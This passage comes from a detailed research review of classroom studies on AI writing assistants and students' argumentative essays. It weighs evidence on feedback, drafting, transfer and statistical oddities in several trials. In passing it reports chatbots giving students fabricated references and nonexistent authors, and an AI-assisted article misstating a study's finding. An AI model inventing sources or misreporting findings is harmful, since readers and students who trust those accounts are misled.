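
The sample of essays also makes the results less certain. The researchers excluded 29 of the 66 because they were incomplete, off topic or had too little argument to score. Excluding them was reasonable, but whether a student finished an essay may depend on how she used VISAR. The remaining 37 averaged 710 words, with a standard deviation of 513. Longer essays have more room for evidence and give students more occasions to use VISAR's features, and the regressions don't adjust for length either.

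Two researchers agreed well on which essays to keep, but only one person scored them. Another teacher might have had a different idea of a good warrant.

A teacher can make some use of the regeneration result without knowing its cause. A student who keeps asking the AI for new drafts may be avoiding the thinking or may be stuck. In either case, it's worth asking her what she is trying to argue.

### Opposing views were still the weakest part

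The essays averaged 4.57 points for evidence but 2.62 for opposing views, a score that also covered how well students qualified their claims. VISAR's sparks could supply counterarguments on request, but students who used more sparks did not score significantly higher for opposing views. The estimated gain was 0.09 points, and the data are compatible with a range from a loss of about 0.4 to a gain of about 0.5.

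The regressions combine all three kinds of spark, so they don't show that AI counterarguments are unhelpful. More than half of the 202 requests were for evidence, and only 51, fewer than one per session, were for counterarguments. A fair test would compare essays written with AI counterarguments to essays written without them, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

Students asked VISAR to challenge their arguments 96 times, if requests for logical weaknesses are included, and to support them 106 times. They seem to have been fairly willing to hear criticism, so myside bias doesn't explain the low number of counterargument requests very well. It is less clear how they used the criticism. In the council experiment, late access to a chatbot led writers to include more opposing arguments in their essays, but the measure didn't require them to answer those arguments.

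Map work, unlike sparks, was associated with better handling of opposing views, by 0.79 points. One of the course's two instructors said the layout helped students see how a counterargument offers a different perspective. On a map, the mining families' objection has its own box. If nothing is attached to that box, the ninth-grader can see that she hasn't answered the objection, which she could miss in a smooth paragraph.

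The cause could also run the other way. An essay that deals with several objections has more boxes to edit, so its writer will log more map work even if she learned nothing from the map. The result is also less certain than the one linking sparks to clearer claims. It would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for 20 tests, and a few sessions with very heavy map use could account for much of it. It is still worth testing with an experiment in which half of a class maps objections by hand and the other half gets them from AI.

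### A quiz taken twice

Yang and colleagues say that students "achieved measurable learning gains". They base this on one section of 14 students, whose average score on the same eight-question quiz rose from 5.79 before using VISAR to 7.50 afterward.

The course had no comparison group, and taking a test a second time is enough to raise scores. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) cites reviews that found typical gains of 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations on ability tests, and usually larger gains when the two tests were identical.

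The gain at Notre Dame was far larger, about 1.8 standard deviations (1.71 ÷ 0.97), so ordinary practice effects are unlikely to explain all of it. But a quiz on writing rules is easier to improve on than an ability test, because students can look up an answer or ask a classmate. The Notre Dame students were also taking a course on the quiz's subject, from instructors who had written the questions. They probably learned something that week, but an ordinary lesson on counterarguments might have taught them as much.

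The quiz tested knowledge of rules more than writing skill. Students improved on questions about whether every main claim needs evidence, whether a rebuttal needs its own paragraph, when to bring in a counterclaim and how to end a body paragraph. Good writers break some of these conventions. In the mascot essay, for example, the ninth-grader states the families' objection and answers it in a single sentence. Another student could know that a rebuttal gets its own paragraph without knowing what to write in it.

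The study did not include a later essay written without VISAR. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a one-week deployment can't show whether students retained anything or could apply it to another assignment, so their phrase "learning gains" is stronger than their evidence.

The nearest thing to evidence of transfer is only the impression of one of the four students interviewed, who reported noticing places where an argument didn't line up "even if I'm not using VISAR".

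### Why a first draft came first

The course's instructors held VISAR back until students had a draft. One told Yang and colleagues that AI used too early "might do way too much of the work for them". This instructor preferred to bring it in when students were looking back at their own writing, with questions such as how they would modify a paragraph if they rewrote it.

Nathaniel Myers, a coauthor of the paper who teaches writing at Notre Dame, had a similar worry when he planned a course on writing with AI. In *Designing a Writing Course in the Age of AI*, he recalls fearing that he might help students avoid "the challenging but necessary work" of writing and thinking.

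The other instructor in the interviews put more emphasis on helping students find "potential lines of argument" and the counterclaims they would have to answer. Writers usually do much of this before they draft. The two views are compatible if students first look for arguments on their own and then use AI to find what they missed, roughly as the course had them do.

Having students draft before using AI also fits the council experiment, in which people given enough time did best when they started without AI. But the Notre Dame deployment can't add to that evidence, because every student wrote a draft first and there was no group that started with AI. Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with help from the AI model Claude, wrongly credits the deployment with finding that students who planned before turning to AI argued better than peers who opened the AI first.

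Students can still use AI to plan and draft after they have written a first draft. Of the 34 students who answered a questionnaire after the week, most said they had used VISAR for prewriting and drafting, and fewer had relied on it mainly for later revision. Some may have gone back to planning once they saw their argument as a map, and others may have started with only a rough draft.

The draft may give students something to judge the AI's suggestions against. Students interviewed described sorting through suggestions and rejecting many. One dismissed a sentence with "this is never something that I would say". Several had found references to authors who didn't exist or links that didn't work, and had used scholarly databases to check.

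These students were capable writers, however. Of the 32 who answered a background survey, 26 rated themselves as intermediate or advanced. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2023 study appears to have drawn on the same university, reported that its average incoming student scored at the 96th percentile on the reading and writing section of the SAT. A ninth-grader with a weak first draft might find it much harder to tell which AI suggestions to reject. Yang and colleagues propose that future studies vary when students use AI, for instance by letting some use it before writing their own outline, and then follow the same students over several assignments.

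## Classes taught with and without AI over several weeks

The Notre Dame deployment lasted a week and had no comparison group. Other researchers have followed whole classes for a month or a semester, usually with one class using AI and another without it. These studies are closer to ordinary teaching than a laboratory session, but the two classes always differ in other ways besides their use of AI.

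*A Cynical Pilot Study on AI-Assisted University Student Writing Development* (Thomas and Huntley, 2026) followed 93 first-year students in a required English course at a Japanese university from April to July. All the students had 45 minutes of English class and 45 minutes of silent reading in English. Those who had class first edited their essays by themselves, and those who read first edited theirs with ChatGPT.

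The students wrote five short essays on topics such as a hobby or their summer plans. They had 15 minutes to write each rough draft in class, supervised by an instructor. They then revised it using a checklist, which included whether their ideas connected logically. One group applied the checklist themselves, while the other used it to ask ChatGPT for feedback. Thomas and Huntley collected the revised essays but scored only the rough drafts.

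A draft could earn up to four points, one each for length, varied vocabulary, staying on topic and accuracy. Between the first and fourth essays, the self-editing group's average draft score rose from 2.77 to 2.97 and the ChatGPT group's from 2.82 to 2.97. Thomas and Huntley left out the fifth essay because its topic seemed harder. They describe the ChatGPT group's revised essays as relatively error-free, so a teacher who read only those might have thought this group was far ahead.

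The self-editing group improved by 0.04 points more than the ChatGPT group. Judging by the reported test statistic, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 points in the ChatGPT group's favor to 0.15 points against it. Both groups improved by about 0.2 points, so ChatGPT may have helped slightly or prevented most of a semester's progress, but a large benefit is unlikely.

### What a rough draft can measure

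When students write their rough drafts alone and use AI only to revise, a teacher can score the drafts to measure how well they write unaided. If a ninth-grader polishes every essay with ChatGPT all spring, whatever she learns from it should appear in the next draft she writes alone on a new topic. The teacher doesn't need to set an extra exam, and scores from several drafts show whether a student is improving steadily.

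A student who has learned to revise well may still write a poor rough draft, though, so a fuller test would also have her revise a draft on her own. She may also take less care over a draft if she knows ChatGPT will correct it, which would lower her score even if her skill hasn't declined.

Thomas and Huntley suggest something similar to explain why the ChatGPT group improved less at staying on topic. Its share of relevant sentences rose from 79 to 94 percent, while the self-editing group's rose from 74 to 99 percent. This difference may be less meaningful than it looks. Some of the rise probably came from students leaving out greetings, since the researchers counted greetings such as "Hello" as irrelevant and the first essay was a self-introduction. The significance test is also hard to trust, because their table gives the gap in improvement between the groups as 0.554, while their averages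 imply about 0.1.

The ChatGPT group did better on accuracy, but only because the self-editing group got worse. Self-editors went from about 10.5 errors per 100 words to 14.3, while the ChatGPT group's error rate changed little. Students in the ChatGPT group may have learned from its corrections, or reading English for 45 minutes just before writing may have helped them. Thomas and Huntley planned to swap the timetable in the second semester to find out.

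How students used the AI is also uncertain. The free version of ChatGPT couldn't handle so many students on one network, so they revised outside class. Nobody could check whether the ChatGPT group asked for comments or for a new essay, or whether the self-editors used AI too. The ChatGPT group handed in more plagiarized work, including some of the rough drafts. Thomas and Huntley had to remove those drafts, but this may have excluded the students who relied on AI most.

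None of the five topics required an argument, so the results are weak evidence about argumentative skill. The method would work just as well in a course on argument.

### Four courses in which essays improved

Four other studies followed courses that taught academic or argumentative writing with AI. *Using ChatGPT as a writing assistant* (Puteri, Cahyono and colleagues, 2025) compared two university classes in Indonesia. *ChatGPT as a Macro-Level Cognitive Scaffold for First-Language Argumentative Writing* (Jumaddil, Rani and Werdiningsih, 2026) compared two classes at an Islamic secondary school, also in Indonesia. *From tool to scaffold* (Alshehri, Lamouchi and colleagues, 2026) studied two sections of a writing course at a Saudi university. *The Impact of ChatGPT on Academic Writing Skills and Knowledge* (Khampusaen, 2025) followed a single university class in Thailand.

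| Study | Students and length | How the groups were formed | What the AI did | Final essay | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Huntley | 93 in Japan, one semester | By timetable | Gave feedback on drafts | Without AI, new topic (fourth essay) | AI 2.97, no AI 2.97 (out of 4) |
| Puteri and colleagues | 35 in Indonesia, nine sessions | Existing classes; the one with lower first scores got AI | Gave feedback and assistance | Timed, same topic as first essay; rules on AI not stated | AI 64.6, no AI 58.7 (out of 100) |
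| Jumaddil and colleagues | 60 in Indonesia, four weeks | Existing classes, by coin toss | Helped find arguments, objections and evidence; criticized drafts | Apparently without AI, new topic | AI 81.7, no AI 74.2 (out of 100) |
| Alshehri and colleagues | 53 in Saudi Arabia, 11 weeks | Existing sections | Offered outlines, arguments and revisions | Timed, new topic; rules on AI not stated | AI 15.2, no AI 11.9 (out of 20) |
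| Khampusaen | 30 in Thailand, 16 weeks | One class, no comparison | Supported writing over five drafts | Fifth draft, with AI | 4.22, up from 2.04 (out of 5) |

The Thai study appears to show the largest improvement but provides the least evidence about learning. Khampusaen compared students' first drafts with their fifth drafts, written with ChatGPT's support. A fifth draft should be better than a first one anyway, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the student. One research question concerns "independent writing competencies", but the study includes no essay that could measure them.

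In the first Indonesian study, the average score in the class with ChatGPT rose by 31 points, from 33.7 to 64.6. The class without ChatGPT rose by 24 points, from 34.4 to 58.7, after the same number of sessions with discussion, teacher feedback and peer feedback. Without this comparison class, Puteri and colleagues might have credited ChatGPT with the entire 31-point gain.

Students in both classes also wrote their final essay on the topic they had chosen for their first, because Puteri and colleagues wanted to keep familiarity with different topics from affecting the comparison. The final essay therefore doesn't test whether students could apply what they had learned to a new topic.

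The final difference of 5.9 points between the classes wasn't statistically significant. It is about half a standard deviation, which would be a substantial benefit if it were real, but with classes of 17 and 18 students, the study could reliably detect only differences nearly twice that size. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 14, so they don't show that ChatGPT helped and are only weak evidence that it didn't.

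### What else the AI classes received

The Saudi study reports the largest difference between classes. Both sections began at 11.2 out of 20. Eleven weeks later, the section with AI averaged 15.2 and the other 11.9, a gap of about two standard deviations. The AI section used a chatbot to generate outlines and arguments, so this course is one of the few that built AI drafting into the lessons.

But the AI section also had lessons on how to frame a problem, compare alternative outlines, check claims against Google Scholar and decide what to credit. For each major assignment, students logged which suggestions they accepted or rejected and why. The comparison section had the same syllabus and equivalent instructor feedback, but not this training. Students might improve just as much without AI if a teacher had them compare two classmates' outlines and defend their choice. Alshehri and colleagues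 acknowledge that the AI section did "substantially more structured cognitive activity".

Students may work harder for a few weeks because a tool is new to them, and a study that ends after 11 weeks can't show whether the effort would continue. Jumaddil and colleagues tried to account for novelty by telling both classes they were part of an innovative program. Afterward, the two classes rated the novelty of their lessons about equally.

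A test can also resemble the training so closely that it favors one group. Besides the essay, Alshehri and colleagues gave students a questionnaire on digital critical thinking, including habits such as checking AI output. The AI section had spent weeks practicing those habits, and its average score rose from 57 to 90 out of 100. Khampusaen's scoring guide has a similar problem because one of its six criteria is how well the student integrates AI.

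The questionnaire results raise a more serious doubt. The comparison section's average went from 56.14 to 56.18, with a reported average change of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.21. If the totals are whole numbers, those figures are possible only if 21 of the 22 students had the same total both times and the other student gained one point. People rarely answer 20 questions that consistently 11 weeks apart.

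The essay marks are also strangely regular. The AI section gained 4.03 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.48, so nearly everyone must have improved by between three and five points. That would require a correlation of about 0.96 between marks on the first and last essays, far higher than is usual for two essays by the same students. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the raters knew which section each essay came from. Alshehri and colleagues advise treating their effects as "preliminary upper-bound estimates", but until someone explains these patterns, the study provides little evidence that AI helped at all.

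### The comparison with the best controls

The secondary school study is the most informative of the four for argumentative writing. Jumaddil and colleagues worked with two eleventh-grade classes of 30 in Parigi, a town in Central Sulawesi. They excluded students who had used ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork. They tested their two essay prompts on 15 other students, found the prompts about equally hard, and then varied which one came first.

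Both classes had eight 90-minute meetings over four weeks. In the ChatGPT class, students used the chatbot first to brainstorm arguments, counterarguments and evidence, and later to get criticism of their drafts. They had to write every sentence themselves. The other class spent the same time on the same stages of writing but got help from classmates through structured peer review.

The ChatGPT class started about 3 points behind and finished 7 points ahead. Adjusted for scores on the first essays, its lead was 9.2 points out of 100. The students had agreed not to use AI on individual assignments, and an AI detector put the average probability that an essay was AI-written at 12 percent. Detectors check the prose, so this one wouldn't have caught a student who got an outline from a chatbot. If students kept to the agreement, though, the lead reflects what they could do without AI on a new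 topic.

A fair coin toss decided which class used ChatGPT. With only one class on each side, the design effect makes the 60 students far less informative than 60 students assigned individually. One teacher taught both classes from scripted plans, which rules out a difference between teachers. That teacher was also the paper's first author, who may have unintentionally taught the ChatGPT class with more enthusiasm.

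The two classes also practiced asking different questions. Weaker students in the ChatGPT class received prompts to copy, such as asking for three weaknesses in the logic of a paragraph. Others asked what a critic might say against the claim. The students may have learned to ask themselves these questions regardless of whether a chatbot or a person answered them. Researchers could separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the chatbot by giving students in the peer review class the same prompts to use with each other.

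Jumaddil and colleagues believe the ban on AI-written sentences was crucial. They contrast their result with a 2023 study by Bašić and colleagues, in which students were allowed to have ChatGPT write prose and did no better than a control group. Puteri and colleagues cite the same study but attribute the lack of improvement to the students' unfamiliarity with ChatGPT. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, and we can't tell which is right by comparing separate studies. That would take two similar classes with the same lessons, only one of which was allowed to let the chatbot draft.

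The study's results are therefore encouraging for chatbots that suggest ideas and objections while students write. They don't show that students would learn as much if the chatbot also wrote the paragraphs, and nobody retested the students a month later.

### Better arguments or better language

A total mark can rise because a student argues better or because she makes fewer grammatical mistakes. The Saudi raters gave up to 8 points for content, 5 for organization, 5 for language and 2 for mechanics such as spelling. Alshehri and colleagues report only the totals, so a gain of 4 points could come entirely from language and mechanics, without any change in the students' reasoning.

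Jumaddil and colleagues report each part separately:

| | ChatGPT class, gain | Peer review class, gain | Extra gain with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization (out of 20) | 5.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Content (out of 30) | 6.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Vocabulary (out of 20) | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Language use (out of 25) | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Mechanics (out of 5) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

About two-thirds of the ChatGPT class's extra gain came from organization and content, but it also gained more than the other class on vocabulary and language use. After a correction for testing five parts at once, its final scores were significantly higher only on organization and content. Jumaddil and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helps with the large-scale structure of an argument but not reliably with its language. Their tests overstate this contrast because they compared final scores without accounting for the ChatGPT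 class's lower starting scores on every part.

Still, separate scores for "content" and "organization" are better evidence of a gain in argument than a total mark would be. But they don't distinguish an essay that answers an objection from one that has a clear introduction and relevant examples. The students had practiced finding counterarguments with ChatGPT, so the most useful result would have been whether they raised and answered any in the final essay.

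Khampusaen also breaks down the scores, and excerpts from students' essays show the kind of change a higher score can reflect. Critical thinking rose from 1.9 to 4.0 out of 5. In the example given for this, a student first argued for homeschooling because "kids can stay at home" and avoid strict teachers. The student's final draft argues that standardized assessment is crucial because homeschooled students without regular evaluations score 15 percent lower on college readiness.

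The new version offers evidence, while the old one appealed to convenience. But it doesn't explain why homeschooling should be judged by college readiness, the warrant a parent who values freedom would dispute. It mentions educational freedom only to set it aside. Its position has also changed from praising homeschooling to warning about it, and we can't tell from the score whether the student changed her mind or accepted the chatbot's view.

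The largest rise in the Thai study was in academic integrity, from 1.5 to 4.5, apparently because the later drafts cite research. One of these drafts credits a finding about grades in physical education to Martinez and Williams, but Khampusaen's discussion of the draft credits the same finding to Liu and Taresh. A citation counts as evidence only if the source exists and supports the claim. One of the Saudi students reported removing a fake citation the chatbot had supplied and looking for a real study instead, which is a better sign of integrity than the number of references.

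### Students writing in a second language

The Japanese, Saudi and Thai students and those in the Indonesian university study were all writing in English as a foreign language, which is typical of the field. *What does AI bring to second language writing?*, a review of 112 studies published between January 2014 and mid-2024, reports that most studied undergraduates learning English as a foreign language.

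Students writing in a second language have to work out an argument and also find the words for it. A Saudi student may be able to explain in Arabic why a piece of evidence supports her claim, but leave that explanation (the warrant) out of an English essay because the sentence is too hard to write. If a chatbot teaches her phrases for explaining evidence, her essays will contain more warrants, although her reasoning hasn't changed. She has still learned something valuable, since the purpose of the course was to learn English. A ninth-grader who leaves out the warrant when writing in her first language probably has a different problem, which the phrases won't solve.

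Students' own reports can be read in the same two ways. *Beyond grammar* (2026) compared ChatGPT feedback with ordinary teacher support over eight weeks among 53 undergraduates learning Chinese as a second language. The students with ChatGPT wrote better final essays and reported gaining more confidence in coming up with ideas. They may have learned to think of more ideas, or to express in Chinese the ideas they already had.

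Results from these students could overstate or understate what AI does for people writing in their first language. Second-language writers may benefit more from AI because grammar and vocabulary take attention away from their argument. They may also be more likely to over-rely on it, because it is harder to question fluent English that they could not have written themselves. Researchers could learn more by having students write one of the final essays in their first language. If practice with AI had made them better at arguing, the improvement should appear there too.

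The secondary school in Parigi is the exception because its students wrote in Indonesian, which the researchers treat as their first language. Their gains in content and organization are therefore harder to attribute to learning a foreign language.

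## School trials in which AI comments and students write

The students in Parigi wrote every sentence of their essays, but ChatGPT helped them find arguments before they began. Students who get AI feedback usually find their own arguments too, so trials of feedback show what AI can add without supplying the essay. One of these trials appears to be the largest randomized study of AI and argumentative writing, and it tested students on new topics without AI.

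### The essay in Brazil's national exam

About 5 million people took Brazil's college entrance exam, the ENEM, in 2019. The exam includes an argumentative essay on a social problem, marked out of 1,000. A successful essay states a position, defends it in two paragraphs and ends by proposing a policy.

*Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) reports a trial with 178 public schools and about 19,000 final-year students in the state of Espírito Santo. The researchers randomly assigned 110 schools to use an online writing platform and 68 to carry on as usual. ICTworks' *Artificial Intelligence Improves Writing Skills for Brazilian Students* (2025) identifies the platform as Letrus. Students were set five practice essays over the school year. As soon as a student submitted one, the platform compared the text with targets for features such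 as length, spelling mistakes and informal language.

In 55 of the schools, software also provided the rest of the feedback, predicting each essay's score and choosing matching comments from a prewritten bank. In the other 55, students at first saw only a rough quality level, and a human grader sent a score and comments about three days later.

This software predates current language models. It could estimate an essay's quality, but it could not discuss the student's reasoning or write a paragraph for her.

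The researchers measured the effect with two essays that students wrote at the end of the year. One was the official exam essay, on access to cinema. The other, on Brazilian Portuguese and national identity, was part of the state's own tests. The last practice topic, art and social change, happened to resemble the cinema topic, but the gains were similar on both essays. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with schools that didn't have the platform:

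| | AI only | AI and human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole argumentative essay | 0.09† | 0.09† |
| Grammar and cohesion | 0.06† | 0.07† |
| Developing and defending a position | 0.06† | 0.04 |
| Policy proposal | 0.14† | 0.16† |
| Narrative essay | 0.04 | 0.00 |

† Statistically significant at the 5 percent level, before correction for multiple tests.

The overall gain is small, about 17 points out of 1,000 when estimated from the spread of scores in these schools the year before. Ferman and colleagues calculate that it closes 9 percent of the gap between public and private schools. The gain is an average over all students in the platform schools, where 75 to 80 percent of students submitted each practice essay.

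The largest gain was in the policy proposal, which Ferman and colleagues consider the most sophisticated skill in the exam. But the platform also checked for the elements of a proposal and for words naming who should act, which may explain the gain. A student could learn from these checks to write that the culture ministry should fund rural cinemas, without thinking any harder about whether that would work.

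Scores for developing and defending a position, the closest measure of argumentative skill, rose by only 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. None of the exam's five criteria specifically covers answering an objection, so the trial provides almost no evidence about myside bias.

Students from platform schools did no better when they also wrote a narrative about a special moment in their lives. They seem to have learned to write this kind of argumentative essay rather than to write better in general.

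The quarter of students with the lowest language scores at the start gained 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 in the other three quarters. The difference could be due to chance, but these results don't support the idea that the weakest writers benefit most.

### More essays and more conversations

Students without the platform wrote an average of 4.9 practice essays that year. Those with AI alone wrote about 1.5 more, and those with both AI and human graders wrote about 1.4 more. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of extra practice and AI comments. Assigning one or two more essays without AI might have produced some of the same gain, although someone would have had to mark them.

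Students also discussed more of their graded essays individually with a teacher, 3.2 with AI alone compared with 2.3 in schools without the platform. Ferman and colleagues take this as evidence that the software freed teachers for individual help. But teachers in both groups discussed about 60 percent of the graded essays, so those in the AI group kept up with a larger number of essays without discussing a larger share.

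The evidence on teachers' working hours is weaker. J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary by the research network that helped fund the trial, states that teachers shifted hours from routine tasks to individual help. The paper finds little evidence that teachers changed how they divided their time. Teachers whose students had human graders reported working 1.2 hours less outside school each week, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and those teachers were less likely to answer the survey.

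### Why human graders made no clear difference

Students valued the human graders, but essay scores rose by the same amount with AI alone. In schools without the platform, 44 percent of students found the comments on their essays very useful. That share was 6 percentage points higher in schools with human graders and barely different in schools with AI alone.

Ferman and colleagues suggest that teachers made up for what the software lacked, which fits the increase in discussions. The human feedback was also less distinctive than it sounds, because the graders' screen showed suggested comments from a prepared bank, although graders had to add a general comment of their own. Many students never saw this feedback. About 70 percent of those who submitted the first essay came back for the human grade, but only half did so for the last.

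The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a real difference between the two systems. The gap was 0.006 standard deviations, with a plausible range from about −0.08 to 0.09, so human graders could have nearly doubled the benefit of the software or canceled most of it. Still, each human-graded essay cost 3.50 reais (about 85 US cents), and a state with a limited budget had no clear reason to pay for human grading. According to J-PAL, Espírito Santo has bought the AI-only version since 2020, for close to 30,000 students a year.

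People may help a student more by discussing comments with her than by sending her more comments. Yan (2024) compared four groups of students writing in a second language. Those who worked through automated feedback alone improved their drafts the most, but those who worked through it with a teacher made the most progress on a later, similar task. A teacher who looked only at the revised drafts would have chosen a method that led to less progress on the later task.

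People can also check the comments before students see them. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* describes a randomized trial in an economics course where teaching assistants could adopt, edit or discard AI suggestions. This improved students' revisions.

### One round of comments from a language model

Students often do better on the essay they are revising than on the next one. *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first randomized trials of feedback from a language model. 459 upper secondary students in Germany wrote an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them, then revised it with either comments from GPT-3.5 or no feedback.

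Students who received AI comments improved their essays more than those without, by 0.19 standard deviations according to automated scoring. They also reported more motivation (0.36) and more positive emotions (0.34). Meyer told The Hechinger Report that she had instructed the model to skip praise and go straight to constructive criticism. Teachers who saw the comments wondered why they were so negative. Comments that began with praise might have had a different effect.

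The students then wrote on a second topic, and those who had received AI comments did no better than the others. This result is compatible with the Brazilian one. With about 200 students in one group and 250 in the other, the German trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.27 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed a gain the size of Brazil's. The German students also got comments on only one essay, while the Brazilians had a year of practice.

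In *Automated Essay Scoring in Middle School Writing*, Greene Nolan and Vang (2023) found a similar pattern over more rounds of revision in the scores of American seventh- and eighth-graders who used Project Topeka, a platform for argumentative writing. Most teachers had students write a first essay alone and then revise it with automated feedback as often as they liked. Revising raised scores by an average of 2.2 points on a scale from 4 to 16. When students later wrote a first draft on a new topic, they scored 0.7 points higher than on their original first draft.

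At most, about a third of the gain carried over. The two figures come from different sets of students, and there was no comparison group, so some of the 0.7 points may be due to ordinary teaching or an easier topic. The new drafts improved most in organization (0.26 points out of 4) and least in support and evidence (0.11). Students can reuse a structure on any topic but have to find new evidence each time.

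Gains can also fade over the years. *How Effective Is AI in Giving Writing Feedback*, an article from the American educators' association ASCD, describes an automated feedback system whose users gained about 9 points on a 900-point state test in the first year, 4 in the second and 1 in the third. Students may have used the system less as they moved to high school.

Meyer compared AI comments only with no comments, so her trial can't show whether a teacher's comments would have worked better. At the University of California, Irvine, Mark Warschauer's team had experts rate human and ChatGPT comments on the same student essays without knowing which were which. According to The Hechinger Report, the experts found the human comments a little better overall. The team later developed PapyrusAI, a writing coach for middle and high school students. No results from a trial of PapyrusAI's effect on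 students' writing appear to be public, and the experts' ratings don't measure whether comments improve students' writing.

### What students change in response

Comments help only if students act on them. In *The Impact of an NLP-Based Writing Tool on Student Writing*, Sairam, Burkhardt and Lottridge (2025) tracked whether students did so in a pilot of Write-On with Cambi!, a tool made by the researchers' employer, Cambium Assessment. The tool highlights the parts of an argument in a student's essay and gives advice when one is missing. It points out spelling and grammar errors but doesn't correct them.

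Eleven teachers in two American states volunteered middle school classes for the pilot, and 262 seventh-graders took part. Sairam and colleagues randomly assigned students to write an argumentative essay with or without the tool. Those with the tool scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on organization and 0.26 higher on both elaboration and conventions such as spelling.

These results are only just significant, and a second test, better suited to scores on a short scale, fell slightly short of significance. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes, 138 students with the tool and 124 without in one place, and 115 and 133 in another. Cambium's own software scored the essays, right after students had used a tool built around similar standards. The effect varied by class, and students with the tool did worse on organization in four of the 11 classes, though chance alone could easily cause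 that with about 24 students per class.

Some of the gain may have come from more students making an attempt. A zero for organization or elaboration meant the student had made no attempt, and fewer students with the tool got a zero. Students without the tool knew they were missing out on something new, which may have discouraged them. Teachers also reported that students were tired because the pilot came after the annual state tests.

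Sairam and colleagues saved each essay every two minutes and sorted the changes into three kinds. Appended edits added text at the end, surface-level edits changed up to three words within the existing text, and substantive edits made longer changes within it. Students without the tool mostly kept adding to the end, while those with it went back into their text more often and made more substantive edits throughout the session. Students with the tool made many of their small corrections in the last quarter, after its comments had shifted from the argument to conventions.

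Going back to edit is a good sign, since students who treat writing as knowledge telling rarely do it. But the researchers defined a substantive edit by its length, so an edit can count as substantive without improving the argument. The ninth-grader would supply a warrant if she inserted "a mascot should stand for the people who wear it" between the poll and her conclusion, but inserting "which is a really important point" would also count as a substantive edit.

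Among students who scored 3 for organization, those with the tool made nearly 11 substantive edits on average, while those without it made just over two. Because both groups reached the same high score, this comparison doesn't show that the edits produced it.

*Generative AI offers more but students revise less* reports an experiment in which 70 graduate students revising argumentative essays were randomly assigned feedback from a teacher or from one of two versions of an AI. Students who got AI feedback received more comments but revised less than those who got teacher feedback.

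### Judging a draft before the AI does

AI feedback can take over the work of noticing what is wrong with a draft, which students have to do themselves when they later write alone. Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence*, asked 459 students to rate their own essays before and after revising, in an experiment with the same design as Meyer's. Overall, AI comments didn't make students better judges of their work. Students who had judged their first drafts inaccurately improved more in accuracy with the comments than similar students did without them. Those who had judged their drafts well became less accurate with the comments, though this came from an exploratory analysis.

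A teacher can protect that practice by having students assess their drafts first. Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, tested this with 1,176 first-year students in 48 sections of university science courses. The students wrote scientific arguments, which graders scored on the claim, the evidence, the reasoning, and the treatment of limitations or alternative explanations. Ates randomly assigned whole sections to one of four kinds of feedback:

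- comments from classmates only
- AI comments straight away
- AI comments after students had assessed their own drafts
- self-assessment, comments from classmates and AI comments combined

Immediate AI comments improved the revised arguments more than classmates' comments did. But on a later test without AI, students who had assessed their own drafts first did better than those who had gone straight to the AI, whether or not they also had comments from classmates.

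This is the strongest recent evidence that the way students use AI feedback affects how well they argue without it. It also fits the council experiment, in which late access to AI worked better than early access when people had enough time. However, the self-assessment groups did more work, and Ates acknowledges that they may have spent longer on the task. No group assessed its own drafts without getting AI comments afterward, so the benefit may have come mostly from the self-assessment.

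### What comments and drafts leave to the student

Suppose the ninth-grader has written that the school should replace the Miner because the mine closed in 1961. An AI could comment that she hasn't explained why a closed mine makes the mascot unsuitable. It could also write the paragraph for her. The two kinds of help divide the work differently:

| Part of the work | AI comments on her draft | AI writes the paragraph |
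|---|---|---|
| Choosing reasons and evidence | Student | Mostly AI |
| Noticing that the warrant is missing | AI, unless she checks first | Nobody needs to |
| Working out the warrant | Student | AI |
| Putting it into words | Student | AI |
| Deciding whether the AI is right | Student | Student, if she checks |

Comments should therefore harm learning less than drafts if the pessimistic account is right. But on the optimistic account, they could give too little help to a student who has never seen a warrant.

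Commenting and writing are also hard to separate. If the AI comments "You could say that a mascot should represent today's students", it has supplied the warrant. The Brazilian software couldn't do this, but any current chatbot can, and a student can then ask it for a full paragraph. The benefits in these trials therefore depend partly on tools or instructions that kept the AI from writing.

No trial found so far randomly assigns students to AI feedback or AI drafting and then has them write an argument alone. Comparing effects across trials is no substitute, because the tasks differ. In the cover-letter experiments by Lira and colleagues, the gains from AI drafting were about four times as large as the gain in Brazil, but participants only had to apply five rules of style, while the Brazilian students had to build an argument on a new topic.

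Meyer doesn't rule out AI drafting. She suggested to The Hechinger Report that students could ask ChatGPT for a sample essay, study its arguments and structure, and then write a new draft in their own words. She expects this to work if students put in time and think critically about the sample, but she called it a hypothesis. She was more worried about very weak writers and young children, whom she thought AI tools could harm if introduced too early.

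## What writing logs and screen recordings show students doing with AI text

A student who gets a sample essay from ChatGPT can study it and then write her own, as Meyer suggested, or she can submit the sample. Her teacher often can't tell from the finished essay which she did, and her own account may be unreliable. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students reported using AI for 59 of 129 drafts of a proposal essay but said it had generated the whole essay in only two cases, and nobody could check those answers. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes compared students' answers with ChatGPT logs and found that students under-reported having AI draft text. Other researchers have therefore recorded students' writing as it happens.

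### What researchers can record and count

Each kind of record leaves something out:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | What the student asked for and what the AI offered | Whether she used the reply |
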